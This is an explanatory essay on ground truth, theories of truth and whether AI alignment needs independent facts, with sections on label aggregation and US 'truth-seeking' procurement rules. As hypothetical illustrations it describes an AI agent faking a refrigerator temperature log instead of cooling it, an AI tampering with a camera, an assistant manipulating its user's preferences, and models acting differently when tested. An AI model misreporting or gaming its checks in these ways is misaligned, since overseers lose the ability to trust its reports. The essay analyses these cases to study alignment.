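# Whether AI systems can hold a stable, shared notion of fact: ground truth and the argument that facts are fuzzy

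## Facts, truth and ground truth

Whether an AI system can hold a stable, shared notion of fact is a question for both philosophy and AI alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. It concerns learned models, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. The main case is large language models, which produce text. The question is whether anything ties such a model to facts that do not depend on the model, do not change with the wording of a request, and are the same for everyone. Some argue that alignment is impossible without such a tie. Critics reply that most of the facts people care about are vague, approximate or dependent on context, so the tie could never be as firm as the argument requires.

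Both sides rely on the words "fact", "truth" and "ground truth", and they do not always mean the same things by them.

### Propositions, facts and truth

A proposition is what a statement says, as distinct from the words used to say it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structured Propositions* (1997) introduces the idea with a German speaker who utters "Schnee ist weiss" and an English speaker who utters "Snow is white", and who have thereby said the same thing. Philosophers who accept propositions hold that they are what is primarily true or false, and that a sentence is true only because it expresses a true proposition. They also hold that propositions are what people believe, which is how two people with no common language can share a belief. This matters for language models because a model's output is a string of words, and one string can express different propositions on different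 occasions, as "It's raining" does when said in Glasgow and in Lima.

What a fact is is more contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007) lists three popular views: a fact is a true proposition (or whatever else can be true), a state of affairs that obtains, or an entity of its own kind in which objects have properties or stand in relations. On the first view, the fact that snow is white is just the true proposition that snow is white. The other two place the fact in the world, where it can make the proposition true. The choice between these views matters little to the debate about AI, which depends more on what truth is. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Truth* (2006) surveys the four main families of theory about truth.

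Correspondence theorists hold that a belief is true if it matches the way things are. The belief that the opera singer Samuel Ramey sings is true because the world contains a fact made up of Ramey and singing.

Coherence theorists hold that a belief is true if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. On this view, truth is a relation among beliefs rather than between beliefs and the world.

Pragmatists connect truth with inquiry and practice. C. S. Peirce is usually read as saying that true beliefs are those that would remain settled at the end of prolonged inquiry. William James is usually read as saying that they are those that are satisfactory to hold, because later experience will not conflict with them.

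Deflationists think that truth has no hidden nature to discover. On their view, calling "snow is white" true is roughly the same as saying that snow is white. The word "true" is still useful because it lets a speaker endorse, for example, everything a pope has said without repeating it all.

The coherence theory fits least well with the worry about AI. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, a 2026 paper on failures of reasoning in language models, treats coherence as a property that can be assessed without reference to external reality, and a fluent model can be very coherent and still be wrong about the world. A coherence theorist could reply that the relevant system of beliefs is much larger than one chatbot's output. But the theory is hard to hold without some form of idealism, which leaves little or no gap between the world and a system of beliefs about it, and that gap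 is what worries people about AI. Pragmatism fits the worry better, since on one reading an independent world still constrains scientific inquiry. Deflationism is compatible with either side.

In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) leaves open what truth is and asks by which routes (perception, measurement, records, practical failure) the world can affect a system's output. This seems the right approach for most questions about AI, since we can find out whether a thermometer reading can change a model's answer without settling the nature of truth.

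### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty from the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually follows, usually −ln *p*. For example, in the text "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius", the penalty is about 0.69 if the model gave "Celsius" a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

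The second stage, post-training, further adjusts the same weights so that the model answers questions and follows instructions instead of just continuing a text. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that this method does not by itself reward factual answers and can build in the raters' subjective preferences, including one for flattery. Their criticism is weaker when developers train on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test.

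A model's weights, and whatever information they encode, stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from its weights and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. If a model gives opposite answers to two wordings of the same question, the same weights produced different activations. Researchers who want to know whether a model represents a fact therefore spend much of their time studying activations.

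The penalty in the first stage is calculated from text about water, not from water itself. *Incentives or Ontology?*, a 2025 paper that disputes OpenAI's account of why models make things up, concludes that training produces coherence and that the objective does not permit a model to track truth. This is a fair description of what the formula rewards, but it goes too far as a conclusion about what a model can acquire. People who had looked at things, measured them and corrected one another wrote much of the training text, so a model that predicts such text well will often predict what is true. Reynolds accepts that the effects of past correction can survive training, although a new change in the world cannot reach a model whose weights are fixed unless something else supplies the information.

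### Where "ground truth" comes from

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. The phrase is older than the field. Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, searched dictionaries, newspapers and military archives for its origin. The earliest example in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, from a poem of 1833, uses it to mean a fundamental truth. The technical sense appears in documents on aerial reconnaissance from January and February 1964, now in the CIA's online archive. A footnote in one defines ground truth as determining the actual state of the surface in support of airborne sensors. Another calls for hourly weather reports and photographs of the target, which someone had to collect on site.

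Civilian scientists working with aerial and satellite images took up the phrase in the same decade, and it later came to cover any data set that people consider reliable enough to calibrate a model. *Ground truth to fake geographies* (Gil‑Fournier and Parikka, 2020) connects the same history of aerial photography with machine vision today. Woodhouse counted about 6,100 articles in remote sensing that had used the term since 1965, and about 22,300 in computer science and engineering.

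For reconnaissance analysts, ground truth meant a visit to the site, but in machine learning it usually means a file of labels. Woodhouse would like his own field to drop the phrase even for on-site measurements, because every measurement is an approximation. ISO 5725, the international standard on measurement accuracy, uses the more modest term "accepted reference value", and Woodhouse regards "ground truth" as a colloquial name for it. Roger Hoffer had already complained in a 1972 NASA report that errors in data collection had sometimes turned "ground truth" into false data.

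The complaint applies at least as strongly to labels that someone typed in at a desk, often while other annotators disagreed. Li and colleagues similarly distinguish a language model's accuracy, which is its agreement with a predetermined "ground truth" dataset, from truth, which concerns how a statement relates to reality. A high accuracy score is evidence of truth only to the extent that the dataset is right.

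### Three demands on a "reality anchor"

"Reality anchor" is not an established term in philosophy or machine learning, though "anchor" has related uses. TDWI's *Grounding AI Outputs to Verifiable Reality* (2026), an article for data professionals, calls an output anchored if a reader can trace it to something outside the model. *From Consumption to Reflection* (2026) uses the word loosely, for re-anchoring a conversation in observable facts.

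*Who Drifted* (2026) uses ground truth in a narrower and more exact sense. Developers often have one model, the judge, score the outputs of another system. If the scores fall, either the system has got worse or the judge has changed. To tell which, the paper proposes an "anchor set" of human-labelled items that the judge re-scores at regular intervals. The items and their labels stay fixed, so any change in the judge's scores on them must come from the judge.

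The stronger idea behind "reality anchor" is a standard of fact that is independent of the system, stable across contexts and shared between agents. A standard can meet some of these demands and fail others, so it helps to consider them separately.

Independence means that what is true does not depend on what the system says or computes. This is the realist view that the world exists whatever anyone thinks about it and that our claims are about that world. Human labels are independent in a weaker sense, because they depend on the people who wrote them, though not on the model under test.

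Stability means that the same claim keeps the same truth value whatever the prompt or the day. W. V. Quine's "eternal sentences", whose content does not vary from one occasion of use to another, are an idealised version of this. Few everyday sentences are like that. On Mark Crimmins's account, the proposition expressed by "It's raining" includes a place that no word in the sentence supplies. A model that answers "yes" when asked in Glasgow whether it's raining, and "no" when asked in Lima, has not contradicted itself. It makes sense to require stability only of propositions, with the time, the place and any other relevant details filled in.

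Sharedness means that different agents can consider the same proposition and that the same standard applies to all of them. Philosophers build something like this into the idea of a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on propositions stipulates that they are the "sharable objects of the attitudes", where the attitudes include belief and doubt. Using the same words is not enough to share a proposition, as the rain example shows, and it isn't necessary either, since a German speaker and an English speaker can express the same belief in different words.

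The anchor set in *Who Drifted* shows that labels can meet some of these demands and fail others. Its labels are stable and independent of the judge, and everyone who runs the evaluation can share them. But if the people who wrote the labels were mistaken, their errors will remain in the set. It would still detect a change in the judge, which is all it was designed to do, but it would be a poor guide to the facts.

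### Four questions about boiling water

Arguments about AI and truth often treat four questions as one: whether there is a fact, whether the label records it, whether the model represents it, and whether we can use it to correct the model. "Water boils at 100°C" is a useful example for separating them because hardly anyone would think it controversial.

*Is there a fact?* The sentence "water boils at 100°C" is false as a claim about all water everywhere, but true of pure water at standard sea-level pressure, to the nearest degree. Water boils when its vapour pressure equals the pressure of the air around it, and air pressure falls with height. At 3,000 metres it is roughly 70% of its sea-level value, and water boils at about 90°C. Even at standard sea-level pressure, careful measurement puts the boiling point of pure water at about 99.97°C. The relation between pressure and boiling point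 is a fact, and it would hold even if nobody had measured it. The sentence states part of that fact only once someone specifies the pressure and the precision.

*Does the label record the fact?* The answer key to a true-or-false quiz would almost certainly mark this sentence "true". Whoever wrote the key assumed sea level and round numbers without saying so. A model that answered "false, because it depends on the pressure" would be marked wrong, even though its answer includes more of the physics than the key does.

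A model that completes the sentence correctly may not represent the fact, because the sentence is so common in print that word patterns alone could be enough. Asking for the boiling point at 3,000 metres is only a slightly better test, because that figure is in print too. Stronger evidence would be a pattern in the activations that varies with pressure and that the model uses to answer questions about altitudes absent from its training text.

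*Can the model be corrected by the fact?* Suppose a cook at 3,000 metres has a thermometer that reads 90°C in a pan of boiling water. However well the model represents the physics of boiling, the reading can change its answer only if it reaches the model, through a sensor or because the cook types it in. Reynolds insists that having content and being able to detect and repair a fresh error are different achievements, and that the second does not follow from the first. His example is the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". It may come from a calibrated assay, with logs and reference standards that can be used to find a mistake, or from a text-only model that produces it because such numbers suit the genre. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the assay provides a way to check it against the lead in the sample.

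People often offer an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. A high benchmark score shows that a model agrees with the labels, but not whether the labels are right. An argument that some everyday claim is too vague to be true or false bears on whether there is a fact, but it is little help in deciding whether a model could respond to a thermometer reading.

### Being unsure, and being neither true nor false

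Suppose the cook has not yet used the thermometer and wonders whether the water in the pan will boil above 89°C. She might have a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.7 that it will. The question has an answer that she does not yet know, and measuring the boiling point will move her credence close to 0 or 1.

Suppose she now has the boiling point of water at every altitude, to two decimal places, and is asked whether "Water boils at 100°C" is true. She may well answer "more or less". More measurements would not help, because she is not missing any information about water. It is still unclear how precise the sentence needs to be and under what conditions it is meant to hold. If she answers 0.7 this time, she is giving a degree of truth, which measures how true the claim is rather than how sure she is. Formal theories of vagueness disagree about whether truth comes in degrees, but the difference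 between her two situations does not depend on the answer.

People can also disagree about whether a claim that no one can check is still true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a claim that there is uranium in a region of the universe too distant for anyone ever to inspect. Realists typically accept bivalence, the principle that every proposition is either true or false, so for them the uranium is either there or not, and we just don't know which. A verificationist, who identifies truth with what we could in principle verify, has no reason to say that the claim is either true or false.

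When a language model answers "Is this true?" with 0.7, the number could be a credence (how confident the model is that the claim is true) or a degree of truth (how true the claim is). The difference matters because more evidence can help settle an intermediate credence, whereas an intermediate degree of truth calls for a more precise question. Scoring the answer against a key that contains only "true" and "false" will not show which one the number was.

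## The argument that alignment needs a fixed reality

The argument for a reality anchor starts from what it means for a system to be aligned. It has four steps.

1. If a system is aligned, there is some standard that its conduct can meet or fail to meet.
2. Whether its conduct meets the standard depends on what happened in the world.
3. If the facts could shift with the system's own outputs, or with whoever asks, the system could meet the standard by changing the verdict instead of the world.
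4. So alignment requires facts that hold independently of the system.

Suppose a clinic assigns an AI agent to keep a vaccine refrigerator between 2°C and 8°C. The agent controls the compressor and also writes the temperature log. When the refrigerator warms to 12°C, the agent can run the compressor harder or write "5°C" in the log. If the temperature is by definition whatever is written in the log, both actions succeed, and writing "5°C" takes less effort. We can call that a failure only because the vaccines have a temperature that can differ from the logged one. In a well-known alignment thought experiment of the same kind, an AI guarding a diamond could tamper with the camera instead of protecting the diamond.

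### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is close to a definition, since it makes no sense to call a system aligned if nothing it did could count as misaligned. The premise leaves open whose standard applies (the user's instructions, the law, a moral theory) and how precise that standard is. Some emails are plainly rude, even though nobody can say exactly where rudeness begins. So even someone who thinks most facts are vague can accept this premise.

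Premise 2 is true of the refrigerator but less straightforward in other cases. "Reply in French" concerns only the output, and "don't lie" concerns whether the output matches what the system believes, if it believes anything. Both are still matters of fact, so the premise holds as long as "the world" includes the system itself.

Standards about what people want are harder to protect from gaming. An assistant whose task is to satisfy its user might get her to want whatever it has already done. Her satisfaction would be genuine, and no record would be false. The assistant would have changed the facts and not just the verdict, yet most people would still call this cheating. A standard that refers to independent facts can therefore still be gamed, depending on which facts it refers to.

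Whether premise 3 holds depends on what "shift with the system's outputs" means. The refrigerator's temperature should depend on what the agent does, because the agent's job is to cool it. It would be a problem if the temperature were whatever the agent reported. Even that kind of dependence is sometimes harmless. If the clinic has authorised the agent to book appointments, the agent makes it true that a patient has an appointment by entering it in the calendar. This is safe because the clinic, not the agent, decided what counts as a booking. Premise 3 therefore supports a narrower claim, that a system must not be able to decide for itself what counts as success.

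A standard can vary with context and still be independent of the system, so the other half of the premise, about "whoever asks", proves less than it seems to. A refrigerator at 5°C is cold enough for flu vaccine but too warm for long-term storage of a chickenpox vaccine that has to stay frozen. Whether it is "cold enough" depends on who is asking and why, but in both cases the answer follows from the temperature and the manufacturer's instructions, whatever the agent decides. Even a relativist, who holds that some claims are true only relative to a standpoint, could accept that the standard is independent in this way. The danger is that a system might choose the context that suits it, for example by answering a question about the chickenpox vaccine as if it were about flu vaccine.

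The conclusion follows if we read the premises this way, but it is less useful than it sounds. The refrigerator had a definite temperature all along, yet the agent could still fake the log. The clinic lacked a second thermometer that the agent could not write to. Independent facts make it possible for a report to be wrong, but someone also needs a way to detect the error. Reynolds's distinction between having content and being able to detect an error applies to the people who oversee a system as much as to the system.

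### A weak thesis and a strong one

The claim that alignment needs a fixed reality can have a weak or a strong meaning. The weak thesis is that each task needs some check on the system's work that the system does not control. The strong thesis is that there must be a single, complete, context-free and objective account of the world that settles every claim any system makes.

The four-step argument, together with the need for a second thermometer, supports the weak thesis but not the strong one, because "every task has a check" does not imply "one check serves every task". In logical notation, with *t* for tasks and *c* for checks, ∀*t* ∃*c* Checks(*c*, *t*) does not entail ∃*c* ∀*t* Checks(*c*, *t*). The clinic can use a thermometer for the refrigerator, blood tests for its patients and bank statements for its accounts without combining them into one description of everything.

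A defender of the strong thesis could reply that checks sometimes conflict. Some vaccine vials carry a label that darkens when exposed to heat. If the label is dark but the thermometer's record shows no warm spell, staff will assume that the vial has only one history and that some of their evidence about it is misleading. They are right, but this shows only that the facts behind overlapping checks have to be consistent, which is much less than a complete and context-free account.

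A better reply is that a general-purpose model takes on tasks that nobody listed in advance, so people who arrange checks one task at a time will always be behind. This difficulty is real, but a complete account of the world would help only if the overseers had it, and they don't. Human institutions seem to face a similar difficulty, and they respond by limiting what people may do where nobody can check their work.

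The weak thesis still rules out some practices, such as letting a model grade its own answers without comparing them with anything else.

### Truth-seeking as a safety property

Elon Musk has made the bolder claim that seeking the truth would itself make an AI safe. In an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023, he said he would build an AI that seeks truth as far as possible and tries to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because humans are an interesting part of the universe. He gave much the same rationale that July, when he launched his AI company, xAI.

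This argument is about a goal, curiosity, more than about accurate beliefs. Accurate beliefs do not by themselves produce good goals, since even a poisoner needs to know the right dose. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general version of this point the "orthogonality thesis", according to which more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. Some moral realists would disagree, because if there are moral truths, and anyone who grasps them is moved to act on them, then a good enough truth-seeker would become good. But their argument needs both assumptions, and the second is doubtful even for people, who often lie while knowing that it is wrong.

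Curiosity is not much of a safeguard either. An entomologist who finds beetles fascinating may still kill them for a collection. A curious AI might learn more by experimenting on people than by leaving them alone, or might keep only a few. Musk's argument works only if the AI finds large numbers of free humans more interesting than anything else it could get from the same resources, and it's hard to see what would guarantee that.

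Accuracy still matters for safety. A well-meaning AI with false beliefs can hurt people, just as a well-meaning nurse with the wrong dosage table can. If the system is also honest, its overseers have a better chance of discovering bad goals before it acts on them. Honesty is a separate property, since a system could seek the truth and keep it to itself. Yoshua Bengio goes further with his "Scientist AI" proposal for a system that understands the world without having goals of its own. None of this establishes the strong thesis. An AI that tries to understand the universe needs there to be a universe, but it could succeed without a single description that suits every purpose.

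### "Truth-seeking" in US government contracts

The phrase "truth-seeking" also appears in US procurement policy, where it describes a model's answers rather than its goals. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed as Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models built to follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids them to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as one such dogma. Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings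 and the Founding Fathers. The order applies only to government purchases.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued instructions for carrying out the order in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to write the principles into every new solicitation for a language model and to update their own policies by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report bad outputs, and a summary of the model, system or data. Agencies can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and benchmark scores. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

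As of November 2026 the order still binds agencies, but they have implemented it in different ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, went through several drafts of its contract clause. The March 2026 draft would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, and the June draft would have required them to ensure it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. The final clause, issued on 28 September, is milder. It replaces the principles with a single duty to use reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). It took effect on 19 October, with formal rulemaking still to come, MeriTalk reported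 in *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*.

The Pentagon kept both principles in its new guidance, which Harper (2026) reported on 23 October in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* quotes the responsible official as calling compliance "mandatory" and says contractors have 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a suspect output. Officials can tailor the contract language to the purchase. Lyskawa (2026) warned in November, in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, that they could apply its broad terms unevenly.

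The order assumes that there are facts for a model to get right, and for many questions this is plainly correct. It is harder to settle who decides whether an answer is true. Hickok (2026), writing in *Lawfare*, criticised the OMB memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. The GSA clause gives the government its own check. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may run automated tests for truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its choosing, and may suspend a model at any time. That check is independent of the vendor, but not of the officials who choose the factors. A vendor could pass by making the model more accurate or by learning which answers officials like, and the second would be another case of changing the verdict instead of the world. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the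 Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made the related complaint that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people.

Other critics reject the idea of neutrality. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, argues that the order assumes properly designed AI produces neutral truth. FedScoop's *OMB lays out requirements for agencies to prevent ‘woke AI’* (2025) cites a paper from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that calls true political neutrality in AI "theoretically and practically impossible". This seems a good objection to the order's second principle, neutrality, but a poor one to its first, truth-seeking. The sex of the popes is a matter of historical record, whatever anyone's politics. How much of a wage gap is due to discrimination is also partly a factual question, but people who agree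 on the data may still disagree about what counts as discrimination. The OMB memo itself distinguishes between the two principles, and expects truth-seeking to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

### Human flourishing as a matter of fact

The order treats value judgments as something that can distort factual answers. Some writers on alignment hold nearly the opposite view, that certain value judgments are factual and an aligned AI has to get them right.

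Their argument begins with the weaknesses of human preferences as a target. Preferences change with mood and framing, they conflict between people, and satisfying them can harm the person who has them. One response is to idealise them, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of "coherent extrapolated volition", under which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. But deciding which changes would make people better already requires a standard of what is better. If that standard is another preference, the argument is circular, and if it isn't, preferences are not the foundation.

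These writers draw their alternative from natural law, the tradition associated with Thomas Aquinas. A heart that does not circulate blood is defective because of what a heart is, whatever anyone prefers. They argue that, similarly, facts about what human beings are determine what is good for them, including health, friendship, learning and the ability to direct their own lives. They say we learn these facts through biology, psychology and history, but they do not claim infallible knowledge of them. On this view, people can be wrong about flourishing, as physicists can be wrong about physics, because there are facts to be wrong about.

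The comparison with organs is weaker than it looks. Organs often have several functions (bones support the body and also make blood cells), though natural lawyers can allow for that. The larger problem is that knowing a heart's function lets us tell when it is failing, but not how much a person should give up for a healthy one. Suppose an AI health assistant has reminded a diabetic man three times about his diet, and he orders dessert anyway. Doctors can estimate what the dessert will do to his blood sugar, but medical knowledge can't settle whether his health or his freedom to run his own life should count for more. Natural lawyers may answer that the AI should understand what is good for him and doesn't need to rank goods. But the AI must either remind him again or leave him alone, and either choice puts one good ahead of the other.

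The philosopher Iason Gabriel, who surveyed possible targets for alignment, saw a different problem with aligning AI with people's objective interests. An action may be in my interest even though I'm not entitled to do it, as when I would gain by stealing. The natural-law reply is that theft is contrary to the thief's own good, properly understood. That may be true, but it makes justice part of flourishing, and then we can't determine whether someone is flourishing from the human sciences alone, since a successful thief may be in excellent health.

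A related proposal would put a core of moral claims shared across cultures into the written principles, often called constitutions, that some AI developers use in training. The system would then reason from "cruelty for fun is wrong" as a fact instead of weighing it as a preference. C. S. Lewis collected such claims in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), taking maxims from Egyptian, Babylonian, Hindu, Chinese, Greek, Roman, Norse and other sources and calling what they had in common "the Tao". Supporters point out that eight states abstained from the vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and argue that the disputes were about applications, such as the freedom to change one's religion, and not about whether justice or mercy is good.

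Agreement among such different traditions is some evidence for what they agree on. But several of these societies kept slaves while condemning harm to the innocent, so agreement on the maxim hid disagreement about whom it protected. The proposal also leaves open how to apply such maxims to particular cases, which an AI has to do. For example, knowing that kindness is good doesn't settle how an AI medical assistant should answer a patient who asks about assisted dying.

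If the natural-law account is right, it supports something like the strong thesis for one subject, the human good. The failures of preference on their own show only that we need some way to count a preference as mistaken. In particular cases, a medical test or a person's later regret may provide one.

These writers also say that a standard grounded in facts would be harder to capture, because whoever controls an AI could rewrite a list of preferences but not human nature. But a developer could still train a false theory of human nature into the model. The theory's falsehood would not prevent the training, just as the refrigerator's true temperature did not prevent the agent from faking the log.

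### Cooperation and a shared reality

Another argument for a fixed reality is that AI systems cannot cooperate with each other or with people unless their words reliably refer to the same world, because otherwise they cannot find out whether they agree.

One example comes from Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to the mafia and the others, the villagers, try to identify them through discussion and voting. In one game among language models, the first player to speak proposed looking back at the previous day, although there hadn't been one. The next player then invented events for that day. The villagers soon lost, and they lost two other games with similar confusions.

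Three games are very little evidence. Villagers also often lose when people play, and deception is part of the game. A better test would have the same models play many games with and without a moderator who corrects false statements about earlier rounds. If the villagers won more often with the moderator, that would suggest the false statements had caused some of their losses.

In the example, villagers can cooperate while disagreeing about who is in the mafia, since finding that out is the purpose of the discussion. They cannot get far if they disagree about who voted for whom, because those votes are their evidence. Robert Aumann's theorem that rational agents with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly "agree to disagree" makes much stronger assumptions, and the argument does not need it. The players need a reliable record of the game. Such a record is a local check, so the example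 supports the weak thesis.

People can often cooperate while agreeing on only a few facts. A buyer and a seller of shares may trade because they disagree about what the company is worth, as long as they agree on the price and the number of shares. That agreement depends partly on facts that people created, such as who legally owns the shares. The shared reality needed for cooperation can therefore include rules and institutions as well as physical facts, as long as no single participant can rewrite them at will.

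The same writers who stress cooperation see a dilemma in giving AI systems this contact with the world. A model trained on a fixed body of text needs feedback from reality to correct its picture of the world, and the most informative feedback comes from acting. But it is risky to let a system act before anyone knows that its picture is accurate. The dilemma is real for powerful systems with wide access, but less severe where developers can expand access gradually. For example, a model can read a thermometer without controlling the refrigerator, and can test code on an isolated computer before anyone runs it elsewhere. Such tests give some evidence of how the model will behave with more access, though less if it can tell that it is being tested.

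## Labels as ground truth

Whether labels are a good check on a model depends on how people wrote them and what could show that a label is wrong.

### How ten opinions become one label

Suppose a company wants a model to detect offensive comments. It writes guidelines on what counts as offensive and pays several annotators to apply them to the same comments. It measures inter-annotator agreement, which is roughly the chance that two annotators give the same label, adjusted for how often they would match by luck. It then combines their answers into one "gold" label per comment. Many projects do less to save money. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, report that often more than 90% of the examples are seen by only one annotator, with a small overlap for measuring agreement.

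When annotators' agreement is low, the usual remedy is longer guidelines. Aroyo and Welty describe a set from 2002 that took more than a year to write and required annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here" to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree with one another, but their agreement doesn't make the label any better.

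Majority vote is the simplest way to combine answers. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more careful method that gives more weight to reliable annotators. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, describes it as the foundation of many later models. The method estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, using each to improve the other. Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time call a comment offensive, and a third who is right 90% of the time says it isn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the method favors the minority answer, which has a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, where 0.144 is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 and 0.036 is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1.

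This would be a sensible way to combine three doctors' readings of an X-ray, but it assumes that every item has one correct answer. It also estimates reliability largely by agreement with other annotators, so if most of them share a mistake, an annotator who avoids it will look unreliable.

### What the label does to the model

Suppose seven of ten annotators call the comment "Typical woman driver" offensive, and the model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.7. What happens next depends on how the company combined the votes.

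If the target is the majority label, the penalty for a prediction of 0.7 is −ln 0.7, or about 0.357. A higher prediction would reduce it, so training keeps pushing the prediction towards 1. If the target is the 70/30 split, the penalty for a prediction *p* is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This reaches its minimum of about 0.611 at *p* = 0.7, so training leaves the prediction there.

| Model's prediction | Penalty against the majority label | Penalty against the 70/30 split |
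|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

The larger figure of 0.611 reflects the disagreement among the annotators, which no prediction can remove, so it does not mean that the split is a worse target. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, notes that replacing the single label with the distribution of labels takes one line of code, and says that majority voting became standard because companies built annotation platforms around single labels.

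When gold labels are set by majority vote, asking more people can make them less informative. If 70% of people would call each of several thousand similar comments offensive, then with one annotator per comment, about 70% of the labels will be "offensive", and a model that can't tell the comments apart will learn to predict a probability of about 0.7. With ten annotators per comment, about 85% of the comments will have a majority for "offensive", and another 10% will be ties. With a hundred annotators, nearly all will have that majority, and the disagreement disappears from the training data.

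When a model is trained on the split between annotators, a prediction of 0.7 is a forecast that 70% of annotators would label the comment "offensive". It is not a level of confidence that the comment is offensive, or a measure of how true that label is.

### Why annotators disagree

When annotators split seven to three on a label, the count doesn't show why three of them dissented. One of them may have made a mistake, since annotation is repetitive work. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

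Another dissenter may have imagined the writer as a woman laughing at her own parking. The item is then ambiguous, and knowing who wrote it could settle which reading is right. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about slurs that a group has reclaimed.

Labels are sometimes unreliable because the concept itself is unclear. Aroyo and Welty asked people whether a sentence about a drug and a disease expressed the relation "cause" or "side effect". The two relations had different definitions, but neither experts nor lay annotators could reliably tell them apart in a sentence. An annotator may similarly be unsure whether "offensive" includes remarks that are merely stale and rude.

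Finally, people may understand a comment the same way but judge it by different values. Khurana and colleagues give the example "I hate boomers", whose meaning is clear, although people disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. They call such items "polyphonic" rather than ambiguous because the disagreement doesn't come from missing information.

These causes need different remedies. A company is right to discard a label caused by a slip of the mouse, but if it discards labels that reflect a minority's values, it has taken a side. Sirotkina's classification treats overlapping categories, poor material, bad task design and unreliable annotators as problems that better design can reduce. Only disagreement that follows social identity, such as party, race or gender, counts as irreducible. That line seems too neat, and she says the boundary is a continuum. For example, people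 who grew up with a dialect may label its insults differently from outsiders because they understand the words better. This disagreement follows identity, but the outsiders are mistaken. Xu and Jurgens distinguish systematic from random variation, which helps decide what a model can learn, but a model can learn a systematic error as easily as a difference in values.

Statistics about annotator disagreement are also easy to misread. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) studied 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19 from people in Ecuador and Peru. Four students at a US university scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how closely they matched official health guidance. Differences between questions accounted for 33.73% of the variance in the scores, and differences between annotators for 1.14%. These percentages describe variance in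 scores, not in disagreement, so they don't establish Kellert and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement comes mainly from the questions. The 33.73% could arise entirely from some questions being harder for respondents, even if the annotators agreed on every answer. The 1.14% does suggest that no annotator was consistently much harsher than the others.

They also found that city dwellers scored higher than rural respondents on questions where raters agreed most, but lower on questions with medium agreement. Because these are different questions, the reversal may have more to do with the questions' subjects than with the raters. Whatever the cause, an overall average would hide it, which makes this result more worrying for anyone who relies on averaged labels.

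### Does more data make disagreement go away?

If disagreement were only random error around one right answer, collecting more ratings should produce a single cluster centred near that answer. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested this on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

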